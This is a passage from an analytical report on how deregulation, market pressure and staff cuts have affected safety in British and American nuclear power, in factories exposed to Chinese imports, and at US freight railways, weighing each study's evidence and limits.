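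The NRC could only advise the states and ask companies to report new schemes. Northeast Utilities (1993) did so in a letter that cited the policy in its own favour. The Massachusetts attorney general wanted to see reports in which the company's safety engineers had criticised its handling of breakdowns, for use in a review that could cost the company more than $20 million. Northeast argued that engineers would write less frankly if regulators used their reports to impose financial penalties. Connecticut's regulators had already accepted this argument. The argument has some force, since a safety report is only useful if it is honest, but secrecy also kept critics from seeing what the company's own engineers thought of it.

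The NRC's policy covered payments to companies, not executives' pay. Northeast reportedly offered its executives the kind of short-term reward that the NRC had warned about.

### British Energy's staff cuts

In March 1991 Britain sold 60% of the two companies that owned most of the coal and gas stations in England and Wales. It kept the nuclear stations because it could not reliably estimate what their waste and dismantling would cost. It supported them with a levy on electricity from fossil fuels. In 1990 the levy supplied more than half the revenue of Nuclear Electric, the state company that owned the English and Welsh reactors. In July 1996 the government privatised the newer reactors as British Energy, which owned eight stations through an English and a Scottish subsidiary.

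Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, prepared carefully for the restructuring. It recruited two more inspectors, involved about sixty in the work, and issued new licences only after reviewing how each company would manage safety. It accepted that the companies planned minimal change. But *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier et al., 2001), written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts that both subsidiaries began large staff cuts three months after the sale. British Energy aimed to cut its staff by a quarter because it expected electricity prices to fall and wanted to be Britain's cheapest generator.

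British Energy's reactors did well by the usual measures. Output reached a record in 1998–99, and the company's pre-tax profit rose 56%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 2.8 to 2.7 per 7,000 hours of operation, and workers' radiation doses fell slightly. Reportable abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station in a year, but the company thought staff were reporting more because of a new no-blame policy.

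In 1999 the inspectorate audited the company after noticing a series of smaller problems, including poorer safety reviews, late modifications and weaker technical advice. British Energy had based its cuts on a forecast that there would be less work, but at the English subsidiary people left and the work did not shrink. The company filled the gaps with contractors, some of whom had just taken severance payments, and the remaining staff had to supervise them as well as do their own jobs. Many worked long hours that the company's records did not show.

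Auditors also found areas of nuclear expertise with only one remaining expert, whose resignation or even holiday could leave the company with none. At the Scottish subsidiary, some technical areas had only contractors, and at least one had nobody. The inspectorate judged the English subsidiary's staffing to be "just sufficient" and told the company to stop cutting staff until it could forecast its workload reliably.

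British Energy replied that it had made its forecasts in good faith. It had expected less design work after Britain failed to sell a reactor to Taiwan, and it had badly underestimated the work that safety reviews of its older reactors would create. By the time it realised this, it had agreed to let many employees leave and felt bound to honour those agreements. It also said that the cuts had fallen on its central engineering departments, while staffing at the stations was essentially unchanged. This is consistent with the good operating figures, but central engineers assess whether ageing reactors are still safe, and mistakes in that work can take years to emerge.

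The audit found no immediate danger at any reactor and had no comparison group, so it does not establish that the cuts made an accident more likely. The state-owned UK Atomic Energy Authority also cut its staff, from about 13,600 to 8,300 between 1988 and 1993. Inspectors later found that the authority relied so heavily on contractors at Dounreay, its reactor site in northern Scotland, that it had effectively handed them control of safety.

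### How advance control of staffing changes works

These findings led the inspectorate to add licence condition 36 to the licence of every British nuclear station. The condition requires a company to analyse the safety effects of a significant change in its organisation or staffing before making it. American and British companies already had to do this for changes to equipment.

The control requires each company to record its safety-related jobs, the skills they need and the people qualified to do them. For each proposed staff cut, the company must then show that it will not lose people whose safety-related work still needs doing. The analysis must cover head-office specialists as well as operators, and foreseeable future demands as well as the present workload. The inspectorate reviews the argument and can object before anyone leaves. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence.

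For example, a company might employ three specialists in the graphite in its reactor cores, and one of them might ask for early retirement. The company would have to show that two people could do the work, including any extra work as the graphite ages, and that it could cope with losing another. If it planned to use a contractor, it would need someone on its own staff who knew enough to specify the job and judge the result. The inspectorate calls a company with this ability an "intelligent customer". If the company's case depended on the workload falling, the specialist would stay until it had fallen.

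British Energy had already created an internal procedure of this kind in 1996 in response to the inspectorate's concerns, but the auditors found that the company had relaxed its own conditions. For instance, a requirement to train a replacement before releasing someone might become a promise to provide training. The main effect of the new rule was therefore to stop the company from waiving its conditions when they became inconvenient.

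Unlike an ordinary safety floor, the condition sets no minimum number of staff. This suits an industry in which stations vary greatly, and it lets a company cut jobs that really have become unnecessary. The inspectorate wanted control in advance because the effects of lost expertise may take years to appear, and experts may be hard to replace. The condition's weakness is that it relies on forecasts, which British Energy had got wrong, and on inspectors who know enough to challenge them. It also came too late to prevent the first round of cuts.

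### The review of three industries

Bier and colleagues compared British nuclear power with American airlines and railways by reading published research and interviewing managers, regulators and union representatives, but ran no statistical tests of their own. They were asked to look for possible harm, so they were likely to produce a list of problems.

They found deregulation easiest to reconcile with safety where safety also helps production. They reported four main problems:

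- Poor finances went with poor safety in airlines and railways, most strongly at small and unprofitable companies, although researchers had not established why.
- Mergers led to safety problems at some airlines and railways, notably when managers had planned them badly, because the merged companies had to combine different working habits.
- British nuclear companies used contractors so heavily that they risked losing the knowledge to supervise them.
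- Staff cuts brought more overtime in railways and British nuclear power, and investigators had found fatigue and understaffing among the causes of major American rail accidents.

Bier and colleagues were also careful to identify conditions that might have protected safety and that American nuclear stations might lack.

| Industry | Conditions that favoured safety |
|---|---|
| American airlines | Decades of steady technical progress, which may have hidden some harm |
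| American railways | Better finances after 1980 and a more active safety regulator |
| British nuclear power | Large subsidies in the first years and a regulator that prepared for the sale |

The NRC's authorised staff fell from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, as American electricity markets opened. The FAA's staff had also shrunk when airlines began to compete. Public-interest groups had warned the NRC that companies might cut corners and postpone investment, and had asked it to expand its inspections. In its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* of the industry (1997), the NRC acknowledged concerns about public safety but, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly, concluded that its existing rules were sufficient.

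### The sale of American reactors

Between 1999 and 2007, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The other reactors stayed with utilities whose prices regulators still controlled. Researchers therefore had a large group of similar operations in the same country that the change did not affect, which the airline studies had lacked.

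*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold reactors with unsold ones, allowing for differences in size and technology. The sales depended more on state policy than on the condition of particular reactors. Davis and Wolfram note that utilities sold nuclear stations in every state where regulators pressed for sales except California. This makes it less likely that buyers simply picked the safest reactors, although the states that opened their markets may have differed in other ways.

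Hausman relied on several early-warning measures:

- unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction, which the NRC calls initiating events
- fires
- the more serious enforcement actions by the NRC
- workers' exposure to radiation

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, and she reported falls in all four measures in a summary for the London School of Economics. The estimates were imprecise because the events were infrequent, but their direction stayed the same when she changed the method.

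Davis and Wolfram found that automatic emergency shutdowns, a related measure, also became less frequent at the sold reactors. The fall could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.09), but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5%. They found that the sold reactors produced about 10% more electricity, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages. If a reactor runs for 10% more hours with the same number of malfunctions, its malfunction rate per hour falls by about 9%, so an unchanged safety record is slightly more reassuring when output has risen.

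Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the research on initiating events and reported problems with its data and methods. After correcting these, they found that the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. It was not significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

Ending the sample before 2008 discards much of the record after the sales, which makes any real effect harder to detect. But a lasting improvement should still be visible when only 2008 and 2009 are left out, so the apparent safety gain on this measure depends heavily on those two years. Lei and Tsai's result is a reason to doubt that the sales improved safety, but it is not evidence that they harmed it. Their corrections concerned initiating events, so they do not directly challenge Hausman's results for fires, enforcement and radiation.

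All of these measures are limited because nobody can directly observe the probability of a large release of radiation, the danger that matters most. Hausman assumes that reactors with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have a disaster. That is plausible for equipment that runs every day, but Millstone's sump screens and British Energy's missing experts would not have shown up in a count of emergency shutdowns. Managers can also lower the count without making the plant safer, for example by making automatic shutdowns less likely to trigger.

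Lei, Tsai and Kleit found in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity* (2017) that owners of deregulated reactors were more likely to invest in raising their maximum power. These owners were therefore still spending money on their reactors, but they were doing so to increase output, and running a reactor above its original limit may use up some of the margin its designers allowed.

Opening the market also created a risk outside the stations, in the grid. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its cooling pumps still need electricity, normally from the grid. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid supply, a tsunami then destroyed the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai studied reports from 104 American reactors from 1990 to 2011 and found that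 grid faults were significantly more likely to stop a reactor or cut off its outside power after its region set up a competitive wholesale market.

Tsai attributed the increase to power travelling further and in larger amounts than the grid's planners had expected, rather than to neglect. Broken equipment and human error did not account for the rise. Station owners could not have prevented it, and a study of their conduct alone would miss it.

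### What a shutdown costs the owner

Hausman argues that the sold reactors have a good record because safety problems stop production, which is very expensive for a company that sells at market prices. Davis and Wolfram describe a typical station with two reactors and a capacity of 2,000 megawatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it earns $120,000 an hour and spends about $14,000 of that on fuel. Nearly all its other costs, such as wages, continue whether or not it runs. Each hour of shutdown therefore costs the owner about $106,000, and a two-week shutdown costs about $36 million.

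A regulated utility in the same position has to generate or buy replacement power at a higher cost, but it can usually pass that cost on to its customers. A state commission may refuse to allow this if managers were at fault, but Davis and Wolfram say that commissions rarely refuse, because they find it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and do not want to appear to endanger safety.

Suppose $1 million of extra maintenance would reduce the yearly chance of a two-week shutdown from 15% to 10%. A company selling at market prices would expect to save 5% of the $36 million a shutdown costs, or $1.8 million, so the work pays for itself. A regulated utility that can pass on 90% of the cost of a shutdown expects to save only $180,000. If it can also charge customers for the maintenance, it has little financial reason either to do the work or to skip it. But commissions usually leave prices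 unchanged between reviews, and until the next review the utility keeps whatever it saves by skipping the work.

This helps to explain why Northeast fared differently from the companies that later bought reactors. Northeast cut costs in expectation of competition while it was still a regulated utility, so it could keep savings on maintenance but did not yet bear the full cost of a shutdown. The danger may therefore be greatest after competition is announced but before it arrives. British Energy only partly fits this pattern. It was already selling into a market and maintained its equipment well, but it lost engineers whose absence did not immediately affect output.

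Northeast's executives also had their own reasons to risk closure for the sake of income, and the NRC had tolerated the company's conduct for years. When the reactor sales began in 1999, buyers could see from Millstone that the NRC would keep a whole station shut. That probably made later owners more careful, although no study has tested it. Some buyers also specialised in nuclear power and ran many reactors. Davis and Wolfram found that this concentration of ownership improved efficiency but explained very little of the total gain.

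Hausman stresses that market pressure works only alongside strict safety regulation. Limited liability still shields owners from the full cost of an accident, and the cost of a shutdown deters neglect partly because the regulator can order one. She also warns that her results may not hold for a reactor that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs that would pay off only over many years.

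This situation was a real possibility when the markets opened. A 1998 Standard & Poor's study, cited in *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, found that as many as 26 American nuclear sites were vulnerable to closure because their production costs exceeded the expected market price. Connecticut Yankee's owners had faced the same problem and closed the station rather than run it with cheaper repairs. Hausman thinks a safety regulator matters most when an owner in that position decides to keep operating.

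## Factories facing cheap imports from China

The growth of Chinese imports from the 1990s is the closest measured parallel to an automation cost shock. Within a few years, factories in China could sell many goods far more cheaply than American factories could make them. Exposure differed between industries, so researchers can compare them. In data pooled from 1992 to 2011, Chinese imports equaled less than 0.3% of the 1991 American market in the least exposed quarter of industries and more than 7% in the most exposed quarter.

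In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that competition from Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, and they called this estimate conservative.

The parallel with automation is imperfect. American safety law does not apply to factories in China, so not every competitor had to meet its minimum standards. Imports also move dangerous work to another country, whereas automation may shift it to machines.

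### How researchers isolate the shock

Comparing imports directly with injuries can mislead. If Americans buy more furniture, imports rise, but so do orders at American plants, where workers may rush and get hurt more often. Imports and injuries would then rise together even though cheap Chinese furniture caused none of the injuries.

Autor and colleagues looked at China's sales to other countries to tell whether American imports from China grew because of lower costs in China or a change in American tastes. If Chinese furniture is also gaining ground in Denmark and Japan, the cause is probably lower costs in China. Researchers use the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries to predict their growth in each American industry. They then compare injuries with the predicted growth, which excludes changes specific to the United States.

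The method fails if demand for the same goods changes in all the rich countries at once. Autor and colleagues checked for this with a second calculation that isolated changes in China's costs, and got similar results. A worldwide recession is harder to account for, so studies that stop in 2007 are easier to interpret than those that include the 2008–09 slump.

### More injuries at small plants

In *The effects of import competition on worker health*, McManus and Schaur (2016) found that Chinese imports raised injury rates in competing American industries, mainly at smaller plants. A 2014 working paper of the same title describes the study in detail. It used records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, collected from 172,188 plants between 1996 and 2007. Most had at least 40 employees. The researchers estimated this relationship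 over periods of one to six years:

change in log injury rate = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ × log employment) × change in log imports + other factors

Here *b*₁ was positive and *b*₂ negative, so imports raised injury rates, but the effect was smaller at larger plants. Over a typical five-year period, imports from China more than tripled in the average plant's industry. This increase raised injury rates by about 13% at plants near the 10th percentile of size (around 35 workers) and by 10% at the median plant. The effect was not statistically significant at plants with more than 250 workers.

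Injury rates were falling throughout American manufacturing, by nearly 30% over five years at the average plant in the data, so at most small plants imports slowed the decline but did not reverse it. McManus and Schaur estimated that imports accounted for 62,000 to 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year, about 7% of all cases in manufacturing. This estimate assumes that nothing else would have been different without the imports.

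The effect was small over two or three years and became clear after four or five. A study that measured injuries only in the first two years after a cost shock could have missed it.

McManus and Schaur explain the pattern with a model in which today's injuries harm a plant later, through higher insurance premiums, lost skills and poor morale. A plant that closes avoids these losses. Suppose an injury costs a plant $10,000 a year for three years. If the plant has a 5% chance of closing each year, the expected cost is about $27,000. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is only about $15,000. Managers also have to divide limited time between output and safety. As closure becomes likelier, they spend more time on output, so workers produce more but get hurt more often. The extra output may keep the plant open a little longer. This is the going-concern problem applied to ordinary injuries instead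 of a single ruinous accident.

McManus and Schaur did not observe the risk of closure, so they used plant size as a substitute. Small plants tend to be less productive and more likely to close. Workers who fear for their jobs may hide injuries, so they repeated the analysis using only fatal injuries and those that kept people from their normal work, which are harder to hide, and found the same pattern. If workers at threatened plants hid some minor injuries, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

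One comparison-group study used a change in tariff policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep China's low tariff rates. If it had refused, tariffs would have risen by about 31 percentage points in the average plant's industry. China's entry to the World Trade Organization made the low rates permanent, which gave Chinese firms more reason to invest in exporting even though the tariffs they paid had not changed. The shock was therefore larger in industries where the threatened increase had been larger. Over the next five years, the policy raised injury rates by about 6% at the smallest tenth of plants, with no clear effect at the median.

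This second test is less convincing. Lai, Lu and Ng made a similar comparison using industry-wide injury rates and found no effect. They also found that industries with large and small threatened tariff increases were already on different paths before 2001, which undermines the comparison.

### Less money and less care

In *Import penetration and workplace safety*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) used the same eight countries to isolate the import shock and also found that it made American manufacturers less safe. They attributed this to firms having less money to invest in safety and to workers following safety procedures less carefully because they feared losing their jobs.

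A summary of the study by Temple University's Translational Research Center says it used OSHA's plant records from 2002 to 2011. Import competition reduced firms' revenue, market share and spending on safety. The evidence that stress also made workers less careful is less direct. Heavy drinking and binge drinking increased, especially among men, which the study took as a sign of stress. Drinking could make people less careful, but the increase does not show whether anyone skipped a safety procedure. The study period also includes the recession, when demand fell in all the rich countries at once.

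The first cause is consistent with the link between cash and injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw found across American companies. An earlier draft of their work, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), reported that gains and losses of cash had larger effects on injuries at firms with more debt. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw explained that a company short of cash will "often end up servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims" such as safety. Lenders can sue over a missed payment, which gives the company a reason to pay them before it funds training.

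An import shock should do the most damage at incumbents that were already heavily in debt. Falling profits can also put a company in breach of its loan terms, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* found that injuries rose when creditors then pressed for cuts. McManus and Schaur could not test the role of debt because their plant records contained no financial accounts.

### Heavier workloads in Italy

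Italy, which specialised in labour-intensive goods such as clothing and shoes, competed directly with China. In *Trade exposure, immigrants and workplace injuries*, Filomena, Lo Turco and Picchio (2024) compared 103 Italian provinces from 2008 to 2019. They divided each industry's Chinese imports among provinces in proportion to their shares of the industry's workers in 2001. For example, if Italy imported $900 million of Chinese shoes and a province had 10% of the country's shoe workers, they assigned that province $90 million. If it had 30,000 manufacturing workers, its exposure from shoes was $3,000 per worker.

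In Italy, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised the injury rate by 1.8 per 1,000 workers, or 9.6% of the average. The rate counts injuries that take more than three days to heal, which firms must report to the national accident insurer. Injuries that kept people off work for more than a month also rose, by about 8%. To isolate the shock, the researchers used Chinese exports to Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. They left out Italy's neighbours and the euro countries, whose economies are too closely tied to Italy's.

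Men in the more exposed provinces were more likely to work night shifts, especially if they had fixed-term contracts, but total hours did not change. Filomena and colleagues concluded that imports had increased workloads. Night shifts are only a partial measure of workload, and the researchers had no provincial data on safety or equipment spending, so a lack of money could also have contributed.

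They found no significant effect in provinces with many immigrants, and suggested that cheaper labour might have eased the pressure on firms there. But the estimate for those provinces is very imprecise, and is compatible with an effect as large as the one found elsewhere.

When sales fall, a firm can cut staff faster than it loses orders, which leaves each remaining employee with more work. McManus and Schaur cite research on an American recession in which firms raised productivity by getting more effort from fewer people.

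### Safer industries with fewer dangerous jobs

Whole industries can become safer under the same pressure. *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) studied injury rates across entire American industries from 1992 to 2011, again using the eight other countries to isolate the shock. Industries that faced more Chinese competition had lower injury rates. Moving from the least to the most exposed quarter of industries reduced the rate by about 12% of its average.

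The evidence for a fall in serious injuries was weaker. The fall was clear when the researchers compared only the beginning and end of the period, but it could have been due to chance when they followed industries year by year and accounted for unions and safety inspections. They asked readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

Their explanation is that imports eliminated dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. They ranked occupations by injury rate in 1992–93 and divided them into five groups. In the safest group, 0.2 of every 100 workers were injured in 1992, compared with 7.5 in the most dangerous. Industries facing more imports came to employ a larger share of their workers in the safest group and a smaller share in the most dangerous, although the decline is only weakly significant. Imports also reduced injury rates more in industries with a larger share of production workers, who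 do the most dangerous jobs.

Lai and colleagues calculated that imports accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in the average industry's injury rate. That is hard to reconcile with their figures on occupations. Between 1992 and 2011, the two safest occupational groups grew from 32% to 40% of manufacturing workers, while the two most dangerous shrank from 49% to 44%. If every group had kept its 1992 injury rate, this shift would have lowered the average from about 3.2 injuries per 100 workers to 2.9. The average fell to about 1.2, mostly because injury rates dropped by more than half in every group. The shift therefore explains at most a seventh of the improvement.

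The researchers also tested whether imports had made individual jobs safer, and found no evidence that they had. Imports could still have had a larger effect if many of the most dangerous jobs disappeared within each of these broad groups. If they didn't, the two-thirds figure is far too high. Some of the recorded fall may also reflect workers hiding injuries for fear of losing their jobs, which would exaggerate this result but understate McManus and Schaur's.

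### How plants can become riskier while the average improves

These American studies can both be right because they measure different things. McManus and Schaur followed individual plants and could include only those still open at the end of each period. Lai and colleagues measured whole industries, including the effects of closures and lost jobs. A hypothetical industry with two kinds of plant shows how the results can differ.

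| | Workers before | Injuries per 100 workers before | Workers after | Injuries per 100 workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | 2,000 | 12 | 500 | 13.2 |
| Assembly plants | 8,000 | 4 | 6,500 | 4.4 |
| Whole industry | 10,000 | 5.6 | 7,000 | 5.0 |

Every surviving plant has become 10% more dangerous, but the industry's injury rate has fallen by 10% because three-quarters of the foundry jobs have gone. A researcher who looked only at the industry's average would therefore report that imports had improved safety, while following the individual plants would lead to the opposite conclusion.

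The result depends on how many dangerous jobs disappear. If the foundries had kept more than about 1,030 workers, the industry's average would have risen. This may have happened in Italy, where provincial injury rates rose even though they also reflect closures and lost jobs. Much of Italy's most dangerous work may already have gone abroad by 2008, though Filomena and colleagues did not test this.

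Injury rates at individual plants are better evidence of whether incumbents cut their safety margins than the industry average, which can fall because foundries close. That fall still benefits former foundry workers who found safer work, but many found no work at all, and their health may have suffered in other ways. In *The health toll of import competition*, Adda and Fawaz (2020) estimated that the risk of death among American manufacturing workers rose by up to 6% for each extra billion dollars of imports.

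Some of the danger also moved abroad with the work. In *The Hidden Cost of Trade Liberalization*, Fan, Lin and Lin found that when China cut tariffs on the materials and parts its factories imported, Chinese workers' hours increased and their health got worse.

### What softened the effect

Deng and colleagues found that imports did less harm to safety at firms with distinctive products, in industries where a few firms dominated, and where unions were stronger. The harm was also smaller at firms with more social capital, meaning strong ties and trust between people.

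Distinctive products and market dominance probably help by softening the shock itself. A firm whose customers cannot easily get the same thing from China does not have to match the Chinese price, so it keeps more of its profit. McManus and Schaur's published results are consistent with this. Filomena and colleagues report that the effect on injuries was larger when McManus and Schaur left out the industries whose products differed most in quality, and that it was concentrated among firms that had slowed their investment in equipment.

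Unions can resist cuts even when the firm is losing money. Unionized workers can report a hazard or refuse a dangerous shortcut with less fear of dismissal. But Lai and colleagues cite two studies showing that import competition reduces union membership, so a long shock may weaken this protection when workers most need it.

### When exports grew

If lost sales make factories more dangerous, extra sales should make them safer, and in the United States they apparently did. In *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, Li and Liang (2022) studied about 115,000 manufacturing plants between 1996 and 2011. To isolate the effect of foreign demand, they used market openings in countries such as India that happened for reasons unrelated to American factories. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced injury rates by 0.7%. Plants also invested more in equipment, and workers made fewer complaints to safety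 inspectors.

Li and Liang estimated that export growth prevented about 55,000 injuries a year, but this total is unreliable. Their 2020 draft, *Less Pain, More Gain?*, put it at about 4,000, even though it estimated only a slightly smaller effect from $1,000 of exports, at 0.5%. The draft found the largest improvements at plants with high injury rates, while the later version found them at plants with low rates. Both versions found that exports reduced injuries.

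Danish evidence conflicts with this. Hummels, Munch and Xiang (2016), in *No Pain, No Gain*, matched workers' health records with data on their employers and found that rising exports led to more injuries and illness. Li and Liang pointed out that the Danish study focused on stress and on injuries serious enough to need hospital treatment, whereas theirs counted every injury that American employers had to record. They also found that Americans in areas with growing exports reported worse health and exercised less, which suggests the work had become more intense there too.

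Higher sales give a firm more money for safety but also more pressure to hurry, and in the metal mines that Charles and colleagues studied, the pressure to hurry had the larger effect. A factory losing customers to Chinese imports should have less reason to rush, but if it cuts staff faster than it loses orders, the remaining workers may still have to hurry. This may be why falling demand did not make small factories safer.

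### Violations of safety rules

Studies of competition in general disagree more sharply than studies of imports. *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (Islam, Loriot and Rahman, 2025) found that firms facing intense competition broke workplace safety rules more often and paid higher penalties. Cuts in import tariffs made the violations worse. Stronger unions reduced the effect, and pressure from financial analysts increased it. The effect also depended on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by making its products different.

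*Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study counted violations of all kinds, including environmental and consumer offences, at 8,427 listed American firms from 2000 to 2018. Firms under greater competitive threat committed fewer violations, paid lower penalties and had better worker safety practices. Chen and colleagues argue that competition makes misconduct more damaging to firms, because customers and employees who disapprove can easily go elsewhere. After violations against employees, firms in competitive markets had larger falls in productivity and more resignations.

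Part of the disagreement may come from how Chen and colleagues measured competition. They compared the words a firm used to describe its products with the changes in its rivals' descriptions, and treated a close match as a threat. This measure detects rivals moving into a firm's line of business, whether or not they charge less. A firm has reason to protect its reputation when it must win customers with better products, but to cut costs when it must match a lower price.

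This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also used tariff cuts, which expose firms to cheaper rivals, and still found fewer violations. They were cautious about attributing the improvement to competition. The firms they studied were listed companies, many of them large, and McManus and Schaur found no significant harm at the largest plants.

Violation records measure safety less directly than injuries do. A firm appears in them only if inspectors visit, find a breach and penalise it, so a dangerous firm that inspectors never visit has a clean record. Unless inspectors visit competitive and sheltered industries equally often, differences in their violation counts may reflect inspection rates as much as safety.

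## American freight railways since 2017

Between 2017 and 2019, four of the largest North American freight railways adopted a cheaper way of running trains. The Staggers Act of 1980 had freed their prices and helped them return to profit, so they were not cutting costs to survive. In 2025 the industry asked the federal government to let people inspect the track less often if machines inspected it more. The government agreed in part and set conditions under which the change can be reversed.

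### Precision scheduled railroading

Freight railways traditionally held a train until enough loaded cars had arrived to fill it. Under *precision scheduled railroading*, trains run between fixed points on a fixed timetable. Congress's auditors at the GAO interviewed railways, unions and customers for *Freight Rail* (2022), and the interviewees associated the strategy with fewer staff, longer trains and fewer locomotives. Longer trains save labour because a train with 150 cars can run with the same crew as one with 75.

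The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) dates the adoption of precision scheduled railroading to 1998 at Canadian National, 2012 at Canadian Pacific, 2017 at CSX, 2018 at Union Pacific, and 2019 at Kansas City Southern and Norfolk Southern. The executive Hunter Harrison took the strategy from Canadian National to Canadian Pacific and then to CSX, both times after activist shareholders demanded new management. Norfolk Southern, which competes with CSX across the eastern states, followed two years after CSX. Investors compare railways by their operating ratio, the share of revenue spent on operating expenses. BNSF, the only large railway that did not adopt the strategy, belongs entirely to Berkshire Hathaway, so activist investors cannot buy its shares and press it to match a rival.

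This pattern suggests that investors drove the change, although managers may just have copied a method that worked. Investor pressure has continued at CSX, where the hedge fund Ancora helped replace the chief executive in late 2025, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a source hostile to the railways. Shareholders can react to a rival's accounts before a railway loses any freight, so their pressure can come sooner than pressure from customers.

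### Fewer staff and an unclear accident record

The seven largest railways had about 28% fewer staff in 2021 than in 2011. The number of freight cars in service fell by 32%, and the number of locomotives by 5%. Precision scheduled railroading explains only part of these declines, because four of the railways adopted it in 2017 or later, and coal traffic was shrinking throughout the decade.

Officials at the FRA, the railways' safety regulator, told GAO that data for 2011 to 2021 were inconclusive about whether these changes had affected safety. Railway managers said the changes had made operations safer or made no difference. Safety inspectors and unions complained about the staff cuts and longer trains. The FRA planned work on fatigue. GAO chose its 28 interviewees for their range of views, so the interviews can't show how common the complaints were.

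A problem with long trains could easily go unnoticed in overall accident figures. Savage found that most collisions and derailments happened in yards, so a large increase in one kind of main-line derailment might barely change the total. The National Academies instead looked at one group of causes.

### Long trains of mixed freight

The longest trains used to be mostly unit trains, such as coal trains, whose cars are all alike. More recently railways have lengthened their *manifest trains*, which carry mixed freight in loaded and empty cars of different sizes. At the four largest American railways, the average length of long-distance trains, including container trains, was fairly stable until 2018, reached 89 cars in 2021 and fell back to 77 in 2022.

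Mixed trains are harder to control. When the locomotives pull, they stretch the train, and on a curve the tension can drag a car inwards until its outer wheels leave the rail. When the front of the train brakes, the cars behind push forward, and a light car caught between heavy ones can jackknife. A very long train may be stretching on one hill and bunching up on another. Railways limit these forces by choosing where to put heavy and empty cars and by placing radio-controlled locomotives further back. Each railway writes its own rules for this, and the FRA does not monitor them.

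The National Academies cite a study that found manifest trains had 40% more main-line derailments per ton-mile than loaded unit trains between 1996 and 2018. Track and equipment faults derailed the two types about equally often, but human factors derailed manifest trains more than four times as often as unit trains.

The report then gives the rate of main-line derailments at BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific that the railways blamed on how crews assembled or handled the train. The rate fell from about 0.009 per billion gross ton-miles in 2005 to 0.004 in 2016, then rose to about 0.018 in 2020 and 0.014 in 2021. The four railways move about three trillion gross ton-miles a year, so the number of such derailments rose from roughly a dozen a year to roughly fifty.

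The committee also compared the four railways in each of 18 years, which gave 72 observations. Derailment rates rose with the number of cars per train at every railway, and a pattern this strong would arise by chance far less than 1% of the time. Norfolk Southern had the strongest link and 11 of the 16 highest yearly derailment rates. The link also appeared at BNSF, which suggests train length matters whether or not a railway has adopted precision scheduled railroading.

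This result is less certain than the test suggests, because a railway's figures in one year resemble those of the year before, so the 72 observations are not independent. Anything else that changed around 2019, such as a loss of experienced staff, could also have produced the pattern. The committee asked the railways for data on the type and length of individual trains, but the railways set restrictive conditions, including approval of the committee's methods in advance. The committee therefore could not do the more detailed analysis, which could have cleared the railways.

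The railways argued that longer trains mean fewer trains, and so fewer chances to derail. This is reasonable for many causes of derailment, but a longer train tends to derail more cars, which makes a release of dangerous goods more likely. The FRA issued safety warnings in 2023 after a mixed freight train 9,300 feet long derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, although that accident began with an overheated wheel bearing.

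The industry also cites its overall safety record. According to Progressive Railroading's *BNSF continues to make significant strides with safety* (2026), BNSF had 13% fewer equipment accidents in 2025 than in 2024, and a further 12% fewer in the first months of 2026. Union Pacific called 2025 its safest year ever. These figures, like the long decline since 1978, are evidence against a general collapse in safety, but they provide little information about long mixed trains. BNSF's record also cannot show that the strategy is safe, because BNSF never adopted it.

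Since 2020 a federal rule has required each large railway to run a risk reduction programme. The programme must cover changes in operating rules, new technology and cuts in crew size, but not a decision to run longer trains. The FRA checks that the written plan has the required parts but does not judge its quality. The National Academies recommended that railways analyse the risks of every major operating change and that Congress pay for auditors to review the analysis. A railway would then have to justify longer trains much as a British nuclear company must justify staff cuts.

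### What track sensors measure

Under federal rules that date from 1971, inspectors must examine most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Automated track inspection uses lasers, cameras and other sensors on a freight car or locomotive, as Leffler, in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, explains. It measures the track at normal speed while the weight of a train presses on it. The measurements describe the track's geometry:

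- gauge, the distance between the rails
- alignment, whether the rails bend sideways where they should not
- profile, the dips and humps along each rail
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- warp, how quickly that difference changes along the track

Geometry systems can detect faults that are too small for an inspector to notice or that appear only under load. But they do not examine ties (the beams under the rails), fasteners, joints, switches, drainage or the stone ballast, and they are not designed to detect a washout or an obstruction.

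The track workers' union and the railways' trade group each quote a figure on track defects that supports their own case, but neither figure measures how dangerous the defects were. The union, BMWED, says machines can detect only 26% of track defects. It describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors found, which leaves out geometry faults the inspectors missed. The trade group, the Association of American Railroads, says the technology has reduced defects by as much as 90%, but it counts only geometry defects.

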